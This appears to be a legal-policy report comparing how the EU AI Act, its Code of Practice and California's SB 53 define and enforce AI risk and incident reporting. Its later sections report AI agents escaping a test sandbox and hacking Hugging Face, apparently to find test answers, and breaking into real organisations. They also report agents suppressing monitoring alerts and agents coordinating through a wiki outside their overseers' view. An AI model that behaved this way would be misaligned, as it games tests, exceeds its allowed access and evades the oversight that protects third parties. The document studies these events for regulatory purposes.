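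Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, it can act before opening proceedings and can keep a model off the market while it investigates. Urgent action requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act.

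Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not have to show that the developer had broken any rule. The European Commission can act on a smaller danger, but only if the provider has probably broken a rule. That condition may be easy to meet in practice, because a provider whose model poses an urgent danger has probably failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

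### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission called technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said it would use formal powers where those discussions were not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

Some groups wanted the Commission to move faster. In July, days before its new powers began, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, describing Europe's response as "silence". Researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use the powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years. The Commission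 also faced pressure to hold back, as President Trump had threatened retaliation after it fined Google €890 million under a different law.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent testing and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

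The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal discussions. These requests were about copyright and transparency, which concern every general-purpose model, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission will enforce the rules on systemic risk. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate its model directly.

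On 11 September, after more questions about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that AI companies needed to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

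## How does the EU judge severity without a casualty or damage figure?

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't set a level of harm at which a provider must withhold a model. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice set that level themselves, and they must justify it to the Commission's AI Office and keep to it.

The Code has three chapters. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the safety chapter's rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting and released the final text on 10 July 2025.

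### From a list of dangers to a decision

A company that signs must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It starts by identifying the systemic risks the model might pose and writing scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

It then analyses each risk. Staff gather background information (such as records of past incidents), test the model, and work out the steps that could lead to harm. From this they estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

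The severity estimate can be a word or a number. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of a suitable format: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a grid that combines percentages with euros of damage. The last example is the closest their chapter comes to a damage threshold, but it uses letters in place of figures ("X-Y EUR damage").

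Next, the company compares its results with the acceptance criteria it has already set in its Safety and Security Framework, the Code's counterpart to California's frontier AI framework. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon will not be, it must fix the problem before going further. It may have to delay the release, limit who can use the model, or recall it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. SB 53 does not require a developer to set such a stopping point.

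After release, the company monitors how people use the model and must update its report to the AI Office if its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

### How does a company recognise a systemic risk?

Samwald and colleagues started from the three conditions in the Act's own definition of systemic risk and added six "contributing" characteristics:

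- The risk grows as models become more capable.
- It grows as more people use the model.
- The harm can happen faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause a disproportionate amount of harm.

Most of these describe how a harm would develop, and they can distinguish cases that a casualty count would treat alike. An explosion at a chemical plant might kill 60 people and then be over, while the first 60 deaths from a new infectious disease might be followed by many more. Both events exceed a threshold of 50 casualties, but the disease is more likely to cascade and harder to reverse.

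However, the six characteristics don't set a minimum severity. A computer worm that wiped the files on 300 home computers would act fast, its damage would be hard to reverse, and one person could release it, but few people would call it a danger to society. The Act's requirement of a significant impact on the EU market has to exclude such cases, but neither the Act nor the Code quantifies that impact. The Code also doesn't specify how many of the six characteristics a risk should have or how to weigh them.

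### The four specified risks

Whatever its own analysis finds, every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for someone to obtain a weapon or by making the weapon more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
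- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The first three resemble the conduct in California's definition, but harmful manipulation doesn't, and it is the hardest to measure in deaths or dollars. If a model persuaded 200,000 people not to vote by telling each of them tailored lies, it could seriously harm the election without hurting anyone or causing any loss of property.

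Earlier drafts of the Code had a longer list of systemic risks. The first draft, which the European Commission published, listed six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The second draft listed five. It kept discrimination but included automated AI research in a broader category, loss of human oversight. In the final version, discrimination is only one of many examples that companies draw on when looking for risks beyond the list, along with threats to privacy, mental health, the environment and economic security.

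A signatory must always assess the four specified risks, but it assesses discrimination as a systemic risk only if its own process identifies it as one. This qualifies any claim that the EU's approach covers more than California's.

### Risk tiers and safety margins

For each of the four specified risks, a company must define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do, though the company can add other measures such as risk estimates. The company must be able to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

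Suppose a company sets three risk tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can answer textbook questions about pathogens, and the second if it can help trained biologists work out why an experiment failed. It reaches the third if at least 30 percent of people with no training can use it to complete a set of difficult laboratory tasks. The company will not release a third-tier model without much stronger safeguards.

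In a trial, 22 percent of the novices succeed, which appears to put the model below the third tier. But the Code requires the company to leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do, the model improves after the tests, or people get around its safeguards. If the company's past trials came out about 5 percentage points too low, and it expects better tools to add another 5 points, the adjusted figure is 32 percent. The company should then treat the model as having reached the third tier.

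The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. A company that added only 3 points in this example would get 25 percent and could release the model without the extra safeguards.

This example does not include a number of deaths. The company judges severity when it chooses 30 percent, because it has to decide that a disaster becomes too likely when that many novices succeed. It could work backwards to that figure from a casualty estimate, and it could include California's figures in its criteria, but the Code does not require either.

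### Who checks the company's judgement?

The Code divides risk management within the company among several people so that nobody is the only judge of their own product. In the arrangement it treats as sufficient, a board committee oversees risk management, and an executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors it.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. They must not depend on the company financially, and the company must give them enough access, information and time to do the job. The company can go without them if it searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any, but it must then take the added uncertainty into account.

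A company can also skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially add to the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The company therefore judges severity by comparison with a model already in use, without a casualty or damage figure. The older model need not have been through the Code's assessment if it was on the market before July 2025, the company knows enough about it, and the company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

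The outside evaluators test the model, but nobody has to ask them whether the company's tiers are in the right place, so the AI Office is the main outside check on the tiers. A company must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. By the time the model is released, the company must also submit a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company first submits an interim version with the justification.

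The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

### Did earlier drafts contain harm figures?

The drafters do not seem to have removed a casualty or damage figure from the Code. The first draft, of 14 November 2024, had no such figure in its lists of systemic risks or its rules on tiers. Neither did the second, which came out on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

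The drafters did raise the question of a common scale. The first draft would have required companies to sort sources of risk into "tiers of severity", including one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The drafters asked readers what the tiers should be and whether a standard was emerging. They also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act already defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

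The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) let companies define their tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios or "expected harm", and required the tiers, where possible, to be on a "fixed and comparable scale" across all signatories. If the final text had kept that wording, companies might eventually have agreed on a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Instead, it requires companies to define tiers by capability and omits the reference to a common scale.

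The second draft had many other numbers, but they measured companies' diligence. One proposed target was for 80 percent of the tests for the highest risk tier to be state of the art. Another was for companies to spend, on average, 75 percent as many engineering hours drawing out a model's full abilities in those tests as they spent on the same work for their largest project outside safety. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped these targets and described its focus as streamlining and simplifying the Code.

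Under the final chapter, companies must protect their models from groups of about ten skilled hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The €1 million is the attackers' budget, not a threshold for the damage they cause.

### Serious incidents

The rules for events that have already happened are more definite, because a company can see what the harm was. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

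- someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, even if its link to the model is indirect. For example, a death could qualify if a hospital's scheduling software relied on a model that lost a patient's urgent referral and the patient died before anyone noticed.

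Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
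| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

If someone dies on 1 March and the company learns on 20 March that its model was involved, the first report is due by 30 March. The company must report even a suspected link if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

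A company has longer to report a death than a failure of the power grid, so the deadlines do not depend only on how serious the harm is. The authorities may need to know about a grid failure sooner because it can go on to hurt many more people.

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, even though they are not among the harms in Article 3(49) of the Act. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the event may not be a serious incident under the Act unless the theft counts as serious harm to property. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict, so a company might argue that it does not have to report such a theft. That argument would be risky for a signatory, because the Code explicitly names the theft of weights.

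### How much property damage is "serious"?

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure for "serious harm to property". If a model destroyed €200,000 worth of data, the loss might ruin a small business but would barely affect a large bank. They also don't specify whether a company should judge severity by the total sum or by the effect on the victim.

Other words in the definition are also unclear. If an attack on an electricity network cut off a city's power for three days before engineers restored it, the disruption would be serious but hard to call irreversible. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry had widely criticised the definition for having many vague or undefined terms.

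In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents under Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. The law firm Freshfields pointed out that the guidance does not address the separate duty on providers of models with systemic risk. Those providers could follow the guidance's interpretation of "serious harm to property" by analogy, since both duties use the same definition, but it would not settle how the term applies to them.

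For now, a provider that is unsure whether damage is serious has good reason to report it, because failing to report serious damage could lead to a fine, while an unnecessary report takes some staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment.

### Who signed the Code?

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic were on the list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August 2025. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

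The Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign the Code, so Meta has the same legal duties for its models as its competitors. Meta has also published a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's measures with several developers' policies, including version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from July 2025.

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code, and the AI Office will mostly check whether it has done what it promised. A company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the benefits of signing as a lighter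 burden and more legal certainty.

That certainty is limited because following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. The AI Office could accept that a signatory completed every step and still find that it failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

### Would a number be better?

Critics of the EU's approach can point out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two providers each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their model will help someone start an epidemic that kills thousands. One calls the risk unacceptable and adds safeguards, while the other rates it "unlikely" and releases the model. Both could have followed every step of the Code, and only the AI Office could object.

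The Code requires companies to measure risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond current best practice. This makes it harder for a company to get a reassuring result from a weak test, but it doesn't limit how much risk the company may accept.

The companies had also set much of the standard for severity themselves before the final Code came out. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies that the Future of Life Institute compared date from April and May 2025. A company that already had risk tiers could keep them if it could justify them to the AI Office.

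The uncertainty also affects providers, who can face a large fine for failing to mitigate a risk without being told what level of risk is acceptable. Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, thought the second draft was a significant improvement on the first but criticised its "ambiguous language" and unclear rules on deployment decisions. The final text is clearer about deployment, which it allows only if the risks are acceptable, but no clearer about what "acceptable" means.

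Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that many of the harms it covers have no natural unit of measurement. A count of deaths cannot measure the harm done when manipulation distorts an election or a model discriminates against job applicants. If legislators had put a figure of 50 deaths in the definition, companies might have concluded that these harms did not matter. A damage figure would require someone to put a price on a fair election.

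A casualty threshold would also give companies something to argue about, because estimates of how many people a hypothetical attack would hurt are so uncertain that a company could often choose the one it preferred. The threshold would not spare companies the difficult judgement that the EU leaves to them, since developers covered by California's law still have to decide which capabilities could lead to 51 casualties.

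The reply is a convincing argument against using casualties as the only test, but a weaker one for having no figures at all. The drafters already treat the four specified risks differently from the rest, and the harm from at least two of them, weapons and cyberattacks, can often be counted. For those two, they could have set a maximum acceptable chance of a disaster of a given size, while keeping a descriptive standard for manipulation and discrimination. Estimates of that chance would be rough, but companies would have to publish or defend them against the same limit, and it would be easier to spot a provider that accepted ten times as much risk as its competitors.

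Without such a limit, the approach depends heavily on the AI Office. It can see every signatory's framework, so it can compare their tiers and press the companies with the most permissive ones to justify them. So far, though, no public decision shows how much risk the AI Office will accept.

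## What would each law make of the same event?

The same event can create duties for a developer under EU law but not under California law, because of the model's training compute, the amount of harm or the kind of harm. Five hypothetical cases help to separate these reasons. In one, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) and sells it in the EU. In the other four, the model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and its developer has $2 billion in annual revenue, sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. Both laws cover the model in those four cases, which differ only in the harm.

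| Case | California: is the model covered? | California: assess beforehand? | California: report? | EU: is the model covered? | EU: assess beforehand? | EU: report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Yes | Yes, if a serious incident occurs |
| A model-assisted poisoning that seriously injures 40 people | Yes | Yes, if more than 50 casualties were foreseeable | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably |
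| An autonomous cyberattack costing $3 billion, mostly in lost business | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manipulated election with no deaths | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 10,000 thefts by one model, totalling $1.2 billion | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Probably |

### A model between the two compute thresholds

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's compute threshold and below California's, so the duties to assess risks and report incidents apply only in the EU.

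If a terrorist used the model to make a nerve agent that killed 500 people, the developer would still have no critical safety incident to report, because SB 53 limits those incidents to frontier models. A provider that had signed the EU's Code would have ten days to report the deaths. The model would come under SB 53 only if the developer trained it further with more than 7 × 10^25 operations, over twice the amount originally used to train it.

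### Forty people poisoned

Suppose someone with no chemistry training follows a model's instructions to make a nerve agent and releases it in an office. Forty people suffer serious injuries and nobody dies.

In California, the developer has to assess this danger beforehand if it could foresee more than 50 casualties, however many people the attack later hurts. A larger attack is foreseeable if the same instructions would work in a crowded station. It is less clearly foreseeable if the poisoner has to put something in each victim's food, because that limits the likely number of victims. Such a poison may also not count as a "chemical weapon", which SB 53 does not define.

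The developer probably does not have to report the attack, because 40 casualties are too few for a catastrophic risk to have materialised, on the natural reading of those words. If the poisoner had used a stolen copy of the model, a single injury resulting from the theft would have been enough to require a report.

The EU's Code requires the company to assess chemical risks of any size and to report serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. The company probably has to report the poisoning, even though a model that answers a poisoner's questions has not malfunctioned. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers an "incident or malfunction of an AI system", and "incident" would add nothing if it meant the same as "malfunction". The definition also includes harm that a system causes indirectly.

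### A $3 billion cyberattack

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to attack a shipping company and leaves it to work on its own. The agent wipes computers belonging to the company and its customers. Restoring them costs $400 million, and the businesses lose another $2.6 billion in income while they are closed.

The developer probably had to assess this danger under SB 53, because an agent that can destroy $400 million worth of systems in one attack could plausibly destroy more than $1 billion worth in another. But the developer probably doesn't have to report the attack, because the better reading of the act is that lost income is not property damage. Although the total cost is three times California's $1 billion threshold, only the $400 million in destroyed systems clearly counts toward it.

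In the EU, $400 million in destroyed systems and data is serious harm to property on any reading, whether or not lost income also counts. The attack may also be a serious cybersecurity breach, which would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to five.

The outcome under EU law is less certain if the agent only locks people out of their computers for a week and destroys nothing. All $3 billion would then be lost business. There might be no harm to property, and a port that reopens after a week has not suffered irreversible disruption. Although the EU sets no monetary threshold, it still has to decide what counts as harm to property.

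### A manipulated election

Suppose a political campaign uses a model to send tailored lies to two million voters and wins because of them. Nobody is hurt and nothing is stolen or damaged. SB 53 requires no assessment or report, and critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) listed disinformation among the harms that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. Even if the campaign also used the model to hack the voter rolls, property damage would have to exceed $1 billion to meet that definition.

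A company that has signed the EU's Code must assess harmful manipulation before it releases the model. It is less clear whether the company must report the event, because a serious incident of this kind has to involve a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to vote in European and municipal elections but not in national ones. A breach of data protection law would be easier to establish if the campaign tailored its messages with personal data it had no right to use.

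The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies here only by analogy. Under that guidance, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a breach is reportable only if it significantly interferes with Charter rights on a large scale. A breach affecting two million voters would surely meet that test, but one affecting 300 voters in a village might not, even if their votes decided who became mayor.

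### Ten thousand thefts

Suppose a model running without supervision takes $120,000 from each of 10,000 small businesses over six months, $1.2 billion in all. Theft is on SB 53's list of conduct, and the total is above the law's property-damage threshold, so the event meets SB 53's definition only if the thefts count as a "single incident".

The thefts have less in common than the damage from a computer worm, which all follows from one release, because this model picks new victims every day. The best argument for counting them as a single incident is that they all followed from one instruction by one person. That argument fails if 10,000 customers each ran a copy of the model and each copy stole once. The July 2025 version of SB 53, which also counted harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", would probably have covered thefts that followed from one instruction.

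EU legislators also defined a serious incident in the singular, as "an incident or malfunction". The wording matters less here because losing $120,000 could ruin a small business, so at least some of the thefts would probably be serious on their own. If the model instead took $120 from each of 10 million people, the total would be the same, but no single theft would be serious, and a provider could argue that it had nothing to report under EU law either.

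In the EU, the company's duty to assess the danger depends partly on how the model steals. Hacking into bank accounts on this scale would be a cyber offence, which every signatory to the Code must assess. If the model tricks people into sending money, the company has to identify the risk through its own analysis, although the Code mentions threats to economic security among its examples.

### What happened in July 2026

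In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and put them in a sandbox, a closed environment with no general internet access. Agents running on the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to hacking tests (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

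On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a configuration error had given live internet access to test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

Nobody has reported an injury from either company's break-ins, and no public account puts their damage anywhere near $1 billion.

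### Did California's law require a report?

Those facts rule out the three kinds of critical safety incident that require an injury or a catastrophe, leaving only the possibility that a model deceived its developer.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examined this possibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it. They went through the requirements one at a time:

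- **Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **The exception for tests.** SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception probably doesn't apply.
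- **Increased risk.** The deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest requirement to meet, because the break-in hurt nobody, cost little and was a long way from a disaster above California's figures.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exception for tests differently, saying that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deception. If the exception covered every safety test, the words "designed to elicit" would be unnecessary.

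Their argument about risk is less convincing, because a small loss can reveal a large risk. The agents had escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lack of clear deception seems the bigger obstacle, because breaking out through a software flaw does not require deceiving anyone.

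Later events at OpenAI may fit the deception category better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes an October report in which the company found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did that during ordinary work and hid it from staff, the only remaining question would be whether its behavior increased risk.

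The case for a mandatory report looks even weaker for Anthropic's break-ins. The models did not need to escape from anything if they already had internet access, and public accounts contain little sign that they deceived Anthropic.

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents as California does, so their laws have the same gap. They also see a circular problem, because investigators often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much the risk has grown, until they have the details a report is supposed to supply.

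The break-in might have been reportable under the July 2025 version of SB 53, which covered a loss of control even if no one was injured, but whether this was a loss of control could have been disputed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control" because OpenAI had given the models the task and the access to carry it out, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

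SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state could have received a confidential warning this way that OpenAI's models might carry out such an attack, and still have had no right to a report when they did.

### What did California find out?

It is unclear whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway, because SB 53 reports are confidential. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

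California Attorney General Rob Bonta used his own powers of investigation. In his November 2026 lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. If none of the incidents injured anyone or caused more than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 required OpenAI to report only those that met its test for deception.

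*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called its failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, and the test it proposes involves no casualty or damage figure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

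### Did the EU's rules require a report?

The EU duty to report serious incidents already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. Whether the break-ins were reportable depends on how serious they were and whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

The harm at Hugging Face does not fit easily into the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody was hurt, the site is probably not critical infrastructure, and copying five datasets may not be serious harm to property. However, OpenAI has signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and a model breaking into another company probably counts as one. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, so on that timetable the first report was due by 26 July at the latest.

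OpenAI could reply that its tests fall under Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers think this exemption applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose to gather data. Agents that broke out of a closed environment do not fit that definition.

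The exemption is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that providers must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, starting well before release. One possible reading is that the duties cover a model's development only if the model eventually goes on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, seems to have been on the market already, but OpenAI said that the main one was an internal research model. On this reading, the Act would not cover a research model that never goes on sale, even if it was the company's most dangerous model and the company withheld it for that reason.

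Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has not published a decision on the question.

### What did Brussels find out?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, according to Herbosch. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by 31 July. A briefing is not necessarily a formal incident report, and the difference mattered in later cases.

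In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German wiki for software developers. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the wiki to leave each other results and hints, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Four cybersecurity experts counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. Some agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

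OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, at the code repository RubyGems, although it was in contact with the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming this, and adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The wiki report suggests that OpenAI sometimes tells the Commission about events with little visible harm. But the company may have sent it as a precaution, so it doesn't show that the Act required a report.

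Constantin, citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into both companies.

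The Commission can ask these questions without first showing that an incident was serious, because it can check at any time whether a provider is managing systemic risk. This power may be more useful than the reporting rule. But if the research exemption applies, the companies could dispute questions about how they test unreleased models.

### Harm that builds up

A law with a single-incident threshold can miss a large total from many small harms, as with the 10,000 thefts. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes this problem more generally in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She distinguishes decisive risks, in which AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. The smaller harms include manipulation, security failures, surveillance, loss of trust and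 economic disruption, and they can make each other worse.

Kasirzadeh is concerned with human extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation, but her distinction also applies to much smaller disasters. Suppose that over several years people receive so many fake emergency warnings written by AI that they stop believing real ones. A river then floods, hundreds ignore the warning to leave, and 200 die. The flood is a single incident with more than 50 deaths, but no model did anything on SB 53's list during it, and none of the earlier fake warnings caused a disaster by itself.

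SB 53's definition covers decisive harms but leaves out most accumulative ones. The EU's definition of systemic risk can include both, because a negative effect on society need not come from one event. Loss of trust in emergency warnings could qualify as a systemic risk under the EU definition if the risk were specific to the most capable models. That would be difficult to prove, since older models can also write a convincing fake warning.

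*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, including Kasirzadeh, gives an idea of how much this difference covers. It follows the EU's definition and treats systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. Its review of 86 papers, selected from 1,781 documents, found 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories range from environmental harm and structural discrimination to governance failures and loss of control.

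Of those four examples, only loss of control has a clear place in California's definition. A failure of governance might contribute to a disaster with more than 50 casualties, but it is not among the model behaviors that SB 53 lists. Neither is discrimination in hiring, however many people lose jobs because of it.

The taxonomy is a survey of researchers' concerns, so it does not show how likely or severe each danger is. A risk can appear in many papers because it is serious or because it is easy to write about. The EU has not turned the whole list into firm duties. Discrimination, for example, is not among the Code's four specified risks.

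EU incident reports also capture accumulated harm less well than EU risk assessments do. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. The essay argues that some of the most serious risks come from interactions between AI systems and build up over many occurrences. On the German wiki, for example, most of the 14,666 edits would not have deserved a report on their own, but together they showed thousands of agents passing information through a channel nobody had given them for that purpose.

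Legislators could solve part of this problem by adding up related harms. For example, SB 53 could count all the property damage that one model causes in a year. That would cover the 10,000 thefts, as well as 10 million thefts of $120 each. But developers would need a way to find harms that victims never connect to their model, and ordinary mistakes by millions of users might push the total for a popular model past $1 billion. Adding up harms would not help with the fake warnings, because they came from many companies' models and much of the harm was a loss of trust.

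### Can other laws deal with the rest?

Supporters of a narrow definition can reply that SB 53 doesn't need to cover every harm from AI. Laws against theft, fraud, discrimination and election offences also apply when someone uses a model, and the agencies that enforce them know those subjects better than the Office of Emergency Services does. A developer with a short list of disasters to assess can study each one closely. If it also had to assess harm to trust, democracy and employment, it might write many pages without learning much about any of them.

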